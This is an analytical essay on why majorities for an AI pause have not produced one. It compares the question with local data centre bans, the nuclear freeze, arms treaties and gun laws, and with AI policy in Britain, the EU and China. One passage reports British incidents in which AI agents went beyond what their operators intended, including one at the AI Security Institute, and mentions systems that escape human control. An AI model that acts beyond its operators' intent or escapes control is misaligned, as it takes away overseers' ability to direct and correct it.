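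The size of the majority can't explain why data centre opponents got their way. In the same September survey, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Congress has passed no such standards. When the survey offered four options for the pace of AI development, only 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. A question with four options splits opinion more than one with two, but a halt to AI development has fewer committed supporters than a halt to building data centres nearby.

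### Why a county can refuse

People affected by a data centre can identify the harms it causes them. Among opponents in Quinnipiac's March poll, 72 per cent cited electricity costs, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise, according to Quorum Report's *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers* (2026). In 2024 the PJM grid region approved 130 transmission projects solely to connect private data centres, according to an analysis cited in NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Bills may not be the main grievance, though. The Harvard-based Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) found that people cared more about how a data centre might affect life in their community than about electricity prices.

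Opposition to data centres falls only modestly with distance. The Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *More Than Half of New Jerseyans Say Data Center Costs Outweigh* (2026) found that 72 per cent of respondents opposed a centre in their own town and 62 per cent opposed one anywhere in New Jersey. Strong opposition fell further, from 54 to 39 per cent, which matters because people who feel strongly are more likely to attend meetings.

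Those meetings recur, and residents can speak at them. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 90 per cent of public comments at hundreds of local government meetings opposed new projects. People who attend are not typical residents, but council members have to face them, and a few hundred angry residents can decide a council election. The same number would have little effect on a Senate race, which helps to explain how an issue can matter so much locally but little nationally. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that in September only 16 per cent of Americans named AI as a policy priority, although most wanted data centre construction slowed or halted.

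The most important difference between data centres and AI pauses is probably who needs permission. A company cannot build a data centre until several public bodies approve it, so opponents win if any one of them refuses or delays. A company can start a training run without asking anyone, so supporters of a pause need a new law, and they lose if a committee chair, filibuster or president blocks it.

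A town that refuses a data centre also avoids the noise and water use whatever its neighbours do, whereas a country that stops training alone still faces the danger from everyone else's models. Fear of China therefore matters much less to a county's decision. The Rainey Center found that voters still cared about the national security case for data centres but were giving local concerns more weight.

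Maine is a useful test of this account because the benefits there were as visible as the costs. Mills could point to a town that wanted the jobs, and she sided with the project.

### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

Public opposition also beat the industry once in Congress. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. The House had passed a ten-year ban. Ted Cruz of Texas led the Senate's version, which made new federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure conditional on compliance. Large technology companies, investors and White House adviser David Sacks wanted a ban.

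The measure's opponents had little else in common. Democrats wanted to protect state consumer and civil rights laws. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, objected to losing their states' powers, and 40 attorneys general from both parties had already written against it. Child safety groups feared losing laws on chatbots and abusive images. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to keep her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She agreed a shorter, five-year ban with Cruz but dropped the deal a day later and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in moving to strike the ban altogether.

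The lopsided vote overstates the opposition to the ban. The 47 senators in the Democratic caucus needed only four Republicans to remove it. Once the ban was certain to fail, other Republicans had no reason to defend it, and even Cruz voted for removal. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

Still, the result shows that industry support is not enough to pass a measure in Congress when a broad coalition objects. Senators who wanted strict AI rules could vote the same way as senators who only wanted states to decide. Supporters of an AI pause would have to get such a coalition to agree on a threshold, an end date and a regulator. The table compares these cases with the failure to pass an AI pause.

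| Who decided | What opponents of the industry wanted | What they needed | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns, cities and counties | No new data centres | A refusal or a local vote | Nearly 500 halts or bans by October |
| State governments | Statewide halts | A new law or order | Pauses in New York and Texas, a veto in Maine |
| Congress, 2025 | No ban on state AI laws | Votes to remove a clause | Won, 99 to 1 |
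| Congress, 2026 | Mandatory frontier safety rules | A new law | None passed |
| Congress and the president, 2026 | An AI pause | A new law | None passed |

Resistance to the industry succeeded most often where it only had to block something. Supporters of a pause can learn only so much from the data centre campaign, because a pause requires more than blocking something, and better organisation alone would not change that.

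### How little the halts stop

Many local governments in the US have halted data centre construction, but few projects are likely to be delayed. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports an October audit in which the research firm SemiAnalysis checked the affected projects one by one. Companies planned about 21 gigawatts of capacity in areas with a halt, but only about 2.3 gigawatts, in three projects, were likely to face delay. For the rest, the halt did not cover the site or the permit, or the timing did not matter. Companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts online the following year, and at that rate 2.3 gigawatts is about three weeks of construction. The audit left out the pause in Texas, so the true effect may be larger.

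Many halts also cover places where nobody had asked to build. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments increasingly writing restrictions before a developer proposes a project. Early restrictions give officials time to plan, but they turn away no existing proposal, so the number of halts overstates how much investment communities have given up.

Companies that are refused permission in one place can build elsewhere. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* (2026) argues that the money "relocates" when a community rejects a data centre. Iceotope sells cooling equipment to data centres and has an interest in reassuring its customers, but the SemiAnalysis figures fit its argument. Trump has also promoted building on federal land, where local zoning has much less force.

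A halt on building data centres does not stop training in existing ones, and even a small new one could do a lot of training. An Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a centre just under New York's 50-megawatt threshold could run about 35,000 of them. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would pass 10^26 operations, the threshold in several federal bills, in about 12 weeks. Newer chips would take less time.

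### Whether halts could lead to limits on compute

Data centre permits would be a practical way to limit compute. Officials already know where large data centres are and how much power they may draw, and companies need their approval before building. A state could approve a centre only if its operator agreed to report large training runs or admit inspectors. That would give regulators information they need to enforce a cap, and a company would find it hard to hide a breach from the authority that controlled its power supply.

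Some evidence suggests that voters would welcome such conditions. In the June survey behind the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), 21 per cent of respondents supported a data centre with no AI-specific rules, while a majority supported one with safety guardrails. However, the institute campaigns for AI safety, and the word "guardrails" may have reassured people who were mainly thinking about water and noise.

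Other evidence suggests that the campaign is not mainly about AI. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in the Annenberg surveys, while Americans' broader views of AI stayed stable. Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* links the protests to local problems and finds that anti-AI sentiment had little effect. If so, companies can satisfy most opponents without accepting any limit on training. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide halts falls when companies promise to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage.

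Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that halts on data centre construction work only if officials use the time to gather data and make the industry more open. New York is using its halt to study electricity, water, air quality and host communities, so the rules that follow will probably concern those subjects. An official who refused a permit because of what an AI model might do would also probably be sued, since zoning and environmental laws mainly concern a building's effects on its surroundings.

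Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed national halt avoids this legal problem by tying construction to AI safety legislation. But like a pause, it needs the approval of Congress and the president. States could act sooner, and if a few set conditions on permits, they might give Congress a tested model to copy. Until enough states joined, though, a company could avoid the conditions by training its next model in a state without them.

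## The nuclear freeze and other majorities for restraint

Supporters of an AI pause need a new national policy and probably an agreement with a rival power, which are much harder to win than a county's refusal of a data centre. The nuclear freeze movement sought something similar in the early 1980s, when it campaigned for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About seven in ten Americans agreed, but President Ronald Reagan rejected the proposal.

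### A halt by both sides

Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed a nuclear freeze to American peace groups in December 1979. Several of them already wanted the United States to stop alone. According to the historian Wittner's sympathetic account of the campaign, *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if they asked both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop. She planned to win over large organisations and the general public before entering electoral politics. The campaign put its headquarters in St Louis, away from the usual centres of protest.

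The movement grew through local votes. In November 1980 a freeze won in 59 of the 62 Massachusetts towns that voted on it, including most of those that chose Reagan for president the same day. On 12 June 1982 between 750,000 and a million people rallied for a freeze in New York. That autumn ten states, Washington, D.C., and 37 cities and counties, together home to about a third of the national electorate, voted on freeze measures, which lost only in Arizona and three of the localities. But the measures were only advisory, and some passed narrowly. California, where Reagan had campaigned against the freeze, approved it by about 52 per cent to 48.

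### Support with conditions

Wittner reports that five polls in 1983 found an average of 72 per cent for the freeze and 20 per cent against, almost the same as in 1982. But this support depended on what the Soviet Union would gain. The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982) describes a New York Times/CBS poll in which 72 per cent supported a freeze, but only 30 per cent would if it gave the Soviets an advantage. Support for a temporary AI ban also fell by 42 points in 2026 when voters could choose guardrails instead.

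In *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report television discussion broadcast six days before the November 1982 vote, the Gallup pollster Andrew Kohut said that 60 per cent of Americans did not trust the Soviets to keep their side of a freeze agreement. He added that the answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded, especially on whether one country or both would stop. The freeze campaign had always asked for a mutual freeze that each side could verify, so these doubts applied mainly to a kind of freeze it had not proposed.

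Kohut also said that the economy far overshadowed the freeze as an election issue. The movement could fill Central Park, but John Isaacs, whose political committee was trying to unseat 12 House members who had voted against the freeze, hoped for only 2 to 5 per cent of voters to base their vote on the issue.

### Congress votes for a freeze that stops nothing

In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a resolution for an immediate nuclear freeze. Other senators offered a rival resolution for a freeze that would take effect only after both sides had cut their arsenals to equal and sharply reduced levels. That August the House voted 204 to 202 to replace the immediate freeze with a call for reductions. Representative John Rousselot supported the replacement but said on television that he was for a freeze "if it is arrived at in a positive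 and constructive way".

The House elected in 1982 passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149 on 4 May 1983. Opponents had used the 42 hours of debate to weaken the text. Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution* describes one amendment that would cancel a freeze if negotiated reductions did not follow within a reasonable period. According to the summary by Voteview (1983), an archive of congressional votes, the resolution also let the United States modernise and deploy weapons until it and the Soviet Union had ratified an agreement. The resolution did not bind the president. In October the Senate set aside Kennedy's version by 58 votes to 40.

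Reagan argued that the Soviets had already built up their forces, so a freeze would lock in their advantage. In a March 1983 speech excerpted by the Reagan Library (2020), he called it "a very dangerous fraud" that would prevent the United States from modernising its weapons. He also claimed that foreign agents had helped start the movement, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it.

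In private, Reagan's staff took the freeze movement seriously. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* cites White House memos, including one in which an aide proposed adopting "freeze language" to win over part of the movement. Maar thinks Reagan's plan for a space-based missile defence, announced in March 1983, took away much of the campaign's momentum by giving people who feared nuclear war something else to hope for.

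Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate in 1984, supported the freeze and lost 49 of the 50 states. By then Reagan was presenting himself as a candidate of peace, and he told Congress that year that a nuclear war "cannot be won, and must never be fought" (Cortright 2022, *Freeze! The Grassroots Movement to Halt the Arms Race*). Voters who wanted a freeze could therefore choose Reagan for his economic record without feeling that they were voting for an arms race.

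### Who deserves credit for the 1987 treaty

Reagan eventually signed an arms agreement with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, on 8 December 1987. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The treaty went further than a freeze for those missiles but did not stop work on other nuclear weapons.

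Wittner credits the protesters. He reports that in the autumn of 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state that "if things get hotter and hotter" over arms control, perhaps he should offer the Soviet leader the elimination of all nuclear weapons. The treaty's central bargain also owed something to protest. In November 1981 Reagan had proposed the zero option, an offer to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviets scrapped theirs. According to History News Network, Richard Burt, a State Department official, told a European activist that the idea came from her movement's banners. The administration meant the offer to undermine the protests.

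Others credit American pressure. George H. W. Bush, Reagan's vice president and successor, said in 1992 that "peace through strength" had worked and that the government had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd". William Inboden, in a biography of Reagan reviewed by the Claremont Review of Books, argues that Reagan brought the Soviet Union close to a "negotiated surrender". Wittner writes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev and some of his advisers denied that American military power had overawed them. They had an obvious reason to say so, however.

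A third group of accounts puts more weight on the leaders themselves. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, emphasise Gorbachev's pursuit of disarmament. They are physicists who worked with his advisers, so they saw his side closely but may overrate it. Melvyn Leffler argues in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) that Reagan's willingness to talk mattered more than his military buildup.

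The timing suggests that Gorbachev was the main reason the treaty came when it did. The American buildup was under way from 1981, but the Soviets walked out of the missile talks in November 1983 and made no deal until after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. The freeze movement had also shrunk by then. Protest better explains why the zero option existed and why Reagan softened his language before he had a Soviet partner. It seems to have changed what Reagan was willing to offer, but he never offered the freeze itself.

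### The test ban of 1963

An earlier campaign, against nuclear testing, got part of what it wanted in law. Open-air tests in the 1950s spread radioactive fallout around the world, and traces turned up in milk and children's teeth. In 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, stopped testing, and President Dwight Eisenhower followed five months later. The Soviets resumed in 1961, and so did the Americans.

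President John F. Kennedy wanted to ban all tests, but the two sides could not agree on how to detect underground ones. Von Hippel and colleagues explain that American opponents of a ban exaggerated how well the Soviets could hide an explosion, claiming that a test in a huge cavern would produce a seismic signal 300 times weaker. The Soviets distrusted American demands for many inspections each year. The 1963 treaty therefore banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside the other's borders. The Senate approved it 80 to 19.

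The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. Ending underground tests took another three decades, and better verification helped. In 1986 American and Soviet scientists set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. That August the House voted to suspend all but the smallest tests if the Soviets did the same. Senate supporters did not win until 1992, with the measure that stopped American testing. Hatfield, who had co-sponsored the original freeze resolution, was one of its sponsors.

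Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, compared more than 500 opinion surveys with four attempts at arms control between 1945 and 1980, including the test ban. He concluded that 60 to 69 per cent support usually influences policy even against powerful officials, and that 70 to 79 per cent practically dictates it. By that rule, the freeze should have succeeded and an AI pause should be having a strong effect. But presidents had taken up all four of Graham's cases themselves. Public support probably does much more to help a president who wants an agreement than to make a president want one.

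### Background checks for gun buyers

About nine in ten people polled supported background checks on gun buyers, more than had supported the freeze, and the president was in favour. Yet a 2013 amendment to expand the checks, proposed after the Sandy Hook shooting, failed in the Senate. Its opponents cared more about the issue. In a Pew Research Center survey that January, 23 per cent of people who prioritised gun rights over gun control had given money to a group active on gun policy, compared with 5 per cent of those who prioritised gun control.

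The nine in ten figure also overstated how many people minded losing the vote. In a Washington Post and Pew poll just afterwards, 47 per cent of Americans were disappointed or angry, while 39 per cent were relieved or happy. Three years later, Maine voters rejected a measure to require background checks on most private gun sales, by about 52 per cent to 48. Many people who approve of a general principle evidently have doubts when they face a particular law and hear a campaign against it.

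The narrower gun law of 2022 passed the Senate by 65 votes to 33. Its extra checks on buyers under 21 were a small part of what the majority wanted, but Republican senators could support them.

### What the successes had in common

| Case | President | Could officials check compliance? | Step on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Kennedy wanted it | Yes, except underground | End tests above ground | Treaty |
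| Nuclear freeze, 1982–84 | Reagan opposed it | Disputed | Halt all new weapons | Non-binding House resolution |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Reagan wanted it | Yes, with inspections | Remove one class of missile | Treaty |
| Background checks, 2013 | Obama wanted them | Mostly, through dealers' records | Checks at gun shows and online | Six votes short |
| Gun law, 2022 | Biden wanted it | Mostly, through dealers' records | More checks on buyers under 21 | Law |
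| AI pause, 2026 | Trump opposes it | Partly | Halt training above a threshold | No vote |

Every successful effort had the president's support, but so did the failed 2013 amendment. It had many supporters, but they were less active than its opponents, and the Senate's rules let a minority block it. Supporters of the nuclear freeze were unusually active but could not overcome Reagan's opposition. An AI pause currently has both problems, because few of its supporters vote on the issue and the president rejects it.

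The arms agreements could go only as far as each side could verify the other's compliance. Negotiators of the 1963 test ban left out the tests they could not reliably detect, and the INF Treaty went further once the Soviets accepted inspectors. By the same logic, governments might start by restricting the largest AI training runs, which are the hardest to hide.

A partial step can also reduce public pressure for a larger one. Once the fallout stopped, fewer people campaigned against nuclear testing, which continued underground for decades. Mandatory tests for frontier models could weaken the campaign for a pause in the same way. Supporters of a pause would have to weigh that risk against the value of having inspectors and records in place if officials later wanted a halt.

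### How AI differs from weapons and guns

Governments owned the nuclear weapons, so Congress could stop American tests by refusing to pay for them. Private companies pay for AI training, so Congress can't stop it by cutting funding. It would have to pass a ban, which a president could veto. But the heads of several AI companies have asked for a slowdown, and the government can restrain American companies without negotiating with anyone, as it did in June 2026.

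The INF Treaty worked partly because missiles are easy to count. Inspectors who watched a missile being destroyed knew it was gone, but a company can keep a hidden copy of an AI model. There is also no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Compute comes closest, but the same amount produces a more capable model each year. Training runs are also harder to detect than underground nuclear tests, which shake the ground far beyond the test site, because the electricity a data centre uses and the heat it gives off could come from other work.

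The speed of AI development may be the hardest difference to overcome. The talks that led to the INF Treaty took six years, and the test ban came five years after the first moratorium. Missiles changed little enough in that time for the negotiators' definitions to remain useful. ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026. An AI treaty that took as long to negotiate would probably need a new threshold before anyone signed it, unless it let a standing body change the threshold.

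## The same gap outside the United States

Britain has no presidential veto, Senate filibuster or super PACs. In 2024 its governing party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models and won a large majority in the House of Commons. Public support for restraint is about as high in British polls as in American ones. Yet Britain has neither passed a law on frontier models nor ordered an AI pause, so obstacles specific to Washington cannot be the whole explanation.

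### What British polls found

The nearest British equivalent to the American pause polls is a YouGov survey of 2,344 adults, conducted on 16 and 17 January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 60 per cent supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, 63 per cent supported prohibiting AI that could repeatedly improve itself, and 73 per cent favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence". The last phrase could mean a pause or only a slowdown, and the summary does not quote the question.

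Milder measures had more support, as in the United States. In the same poll, 87 per cent supported a safety regime for AI development, and 82 per cent supported mandatory tests by the AI Security Institute, the government body that examines advanced models. Respondents apparently did not have to choose between these rules and a prohibition, so the poll cannot show how many of the 60 per cent would have accepted the rules instead.

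Groups that do not campaign for a ban found large majorities for regulation. The best sample comes from a November 2024 survey of more than 3,500 people for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The survey used a panel recruited by random selection, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* reports that nearly nine in ten thought it important that the government or regulators could halt the use of AI products that risked serious harm to the public. Stopping the use of particular products that people already have is a much narrower power than halting training.

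CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89 per cent of respondents to another Ada Lovelace Institute poll, in December 2025, supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. YouGov also surveyed 2,911 adults that month for the research group Diffusion.Au and its partner CPS Insights. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* puts support for giving the AI Security Institute or a similar body "real powers" at 78 per cent. Few people object to a regulator in principle, but respondents to these questions did not have to give anything up for one.

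Unease about AI has grown slowly. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 52 per cent of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI in June 2026, up from 48 per cent in October 2023. Salience also looked low in the five-country survey of June 2025, which included Britain.

### The bill that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies behind the most powerful models (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*). In early December 2025 the technology minister "effectively dismissed" a general AI bill for the foreseeable future, Hersey (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex. The Ada Lovelace Institute published its 89 per cent figure the next day.

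In a short House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one peer said that "wait and see" had produced "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" and denied that a country must choose between regulation and innovation. Baroness Lloyd began the government's reply by talking about productivity and economic growth.

On 7 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament about a run of incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. He acknowledged that one had happened at the AI Security Institute itself (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support. They also wanted him to seek an international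 agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it through a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law, and such bills seldom pass without government support.

Burnham's government offered smaller steps. On 12 October it said it would consider using an existing cybersecurity bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and to protect hospitals and utilities from systems that escape human control. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office describes these as first steps and says ministers still had to work out the details.

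*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's safeguards. Seven of the committee's 11 MPs are from Labour. The government has no legal right to examine a model before release, no power to halt its deployment and no way to compel companies to report incidents. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, so a company might not act when the institute's assessment differs from its own. The committee wanted a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, more targeted laws and an international convention.

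### The minister's reasons

At Labour's conference, Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

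The legal argument is weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, called it an overstatement. Developers may train on licensed material or their own, and those that copy without permission mainly risk a civil lawsuit. Copyright owners also have little power over training abroad. Getty Images dropped the training claim in its lawsuit against Stability AI over an image generator because it accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain.

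If Narayan were right, though, a ban would cost Britain almost nothing, and the government would have little reason to oppose one that 60 per cent of people wanted. His statement of 7 September helps explain its opposition. He said he wanted Britain to be a country that "develops, deploys, and benefits from the most advanced AI". American technology companies had promised large investments a year earlier, and ministers may have feared that a ban would deter future investors even if it stopped no current project. The committee cites estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, so the ministers' critics also take the possible economic gains seriously.

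Disbelief in AI's dangers explains less of the government's inaction in London than in Washington. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister said the government took the warnings "extremely seriously" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. Such statements are easy to make, but Trump would not make them. Narayan also listed harms on which the government had acted, including AI-made intimate images and children's use of social media. Public support probably does not explain why the government acted on these harms and not on the broader warnings. In Diffusion.Au's poll, fewer people wanted tighter limits on children's use of AI (67 per cent) than wanted an AI safety body with real powers. The harms Narayan listed already have victims, and Britain can reduce them without persuading another government.

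### A law that Europe passed and then weakened

The European Union went further than Britain or the United States by passing a broad binding law, the AI Act. Lawmakers have since delayed and slimmed down key provisions. Parker, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, wrote in December 2025 that the EU and Britain were both choosing a lighter approach than they had planned, although research by her institute and others found that the public wanted stricter controls.

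The EU case shows that passing a law doesn't guarantee that public opinion will shape policy, because companies and ministers can keep arguing for delay long after the public has moved on. The European Commission had a reason to listen to them, since it was promoting its InvestAI programme in the same period. But it also joined the call for mandatory testing of frontier models in September 2026, so it had not given up on restraint. It seems to have wanted fewer burdens on European companies and more on the largest developers, most of which are American.

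### What governments did with public comments

Besides polls, many governments learn what people think by inviting written comments. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined what the United States, Australia and Colombia did with the comments they received, choosing these countries partly because all three published the comments. They sorted the respondents into groups, compared the comments with the final documents, and placed each government on a scale of public participation that runs from informing people to letting them decide.

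| Country | Subject | Open for | Comments | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2023 | Safe and responsible AI | Two months | 510 | Published a response and set up a temporary expert group |
| Colombia, 2024 | A national plan for ethical AI | Just over a week | 73 | Issued the final plan six days later, with its structure and content unchanged |
| United States, 2024 | AI models that anyone can download | Five weeks | 326 | Published a report that did not show how comments had influenced it |

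That is about one comment for every 52,000 Australians, one for every 700,000 Colombians and one for every million Americans. The American request contained 52 sub-questions, which would have put off most people without a professional interest. In Colombia, more than half the replies came from academics, and one respondent had trouble finding the draft. All three governments informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their comments, but Aaronson and Moreno rated none of them responsive, because none changed its policy.

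This judgement is slightly unfair to Australia, which explained which comments led to its expert group. Colombia's science ministry told the researchers by email that its staff had used the comments to refine the plan, though the researchers found no sign of this in the text.

The study is weaker evidence about an AI pause than its subtitle, "Policymakers are not really listening to Citizen Concerns about AI", might suggest. None of the consultations was about a pause. The people who reply to such requests are not a representative sample of the public, so a government that ignores them may not be ignoring a majority. In the American case, anonymous commenters argued strongly for open models, and the agency's final report recommended monitoring those models rather than restricting them. This was close to what the commenters had asked for, whether or not anyone had read their comments.

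The study is better evidence that officials in three very different countries could collect opinions on AI but had no routine for turning them into decisions, or even for explaining why they had not. The public seems to know this. Aaronson and Moreno cite a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, in which only 32 per cent of citizens thought their government was likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

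### China

China has no competitive national elections, so a majority that wanted slower AI could not threaten to vote the government out. Officials hear from the public through complaints, online anger and comments on draft rules, and they can choose which of these to act on.

It is also unclear whether Chinese people want a pause. GovAI's review of opinion research, *What does the public think about AI*, finds that people in China and India are often more positive and optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. Respondents in China may be reluctant to criticise a technology that their leaders promote, and optimists can still want limits on the most dangerous forms of AI. But if the optimism is real, pressure on Xi Jinping to accept a joint pause would have to come from officials who fear AI, and American campaigners could not count on a similar movement in China.

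### How far free-riding explains the smaller states

A country free-rides when it benefits from something other countries provide. An AI pause would invite this because it would protect every country from a dangerous model, including those that had not helped bring it about. Each government would therefore prefer to leave the sacrifice to others.

This explanation only partly fits most states. No state can free-ride on a pause that no government has started. Cost would not deter a state without frontier developers, because banning frontier training there would cost little, though it would also achieve little. The committee of MPs noted that companies based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, build most of the leading models. Narayan said that no country could deal with the problem alone, and that openly distributed models made it impossible to be an "isolated island".

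Britain has more reach than that implies. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a ban that covered research as well as training runs would affect some of the people who build frontier models. The government could also stop companies from selling unsafe models to British customers, whoever built them. British users would get most of the protection, so free-riding is no reason to forgo this power. It would not stop people from using openly distributed models, but the best models are not open.

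Free-riding explains why states leave their most costly tools unused better than it explains why they don't call for a pause. If the Netherlands limited sales of ASML's chip-making machines to press for restraint, ASML would bear the loss while the whole world shared the benefit. Asking others to stop costs much less, so if free-riding were the main cause, smaller states should be calling most loudly for an American and Chinese pause. Yet the national leaders who signed September's call did not ask for one. Burnham has promised only a "global code" through the G20, where Trump would have to agree to it.

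| Explanation | United States | Britain | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft support for a halt | Yes, voters preferred rules to a ban | Probably, since rules are more popular | Not clear |
| Low salience | Yes | Yes, in 2025 | Yes, in France, Germany and Poland in 2025 |
| No disaster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Industry money | Heavy lobbying and election spending | Legal limits on election spending | Not clear |
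| Fear of falling behind China | Strong | Not among the reasons Narayan gave | Weak where there are no frontier developers |
| Hope for AI investment | Strong | Strong | Strong in the EU, Japan and the Gulf |
| Officials' disbelief | Strong in the White House | Weak | Weak among those who called for testing |
| Veto points | Many | Few | The EU passed a law, then weakened it |
| Little effect from acting alone | No | Yes, for training | Yes, for most |

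Low salience, the lack of a disaster and the hope for investment are present in every country in the table, so comparing them cannot establish which matters most. Britain is more useful for ruling out claims that a particular obstacle is necessary for inaction. Its government held back even though it faced few veto points and its ministers accepted the warnings, which gives American campaigners a reason to doubt that a new president would be enough.
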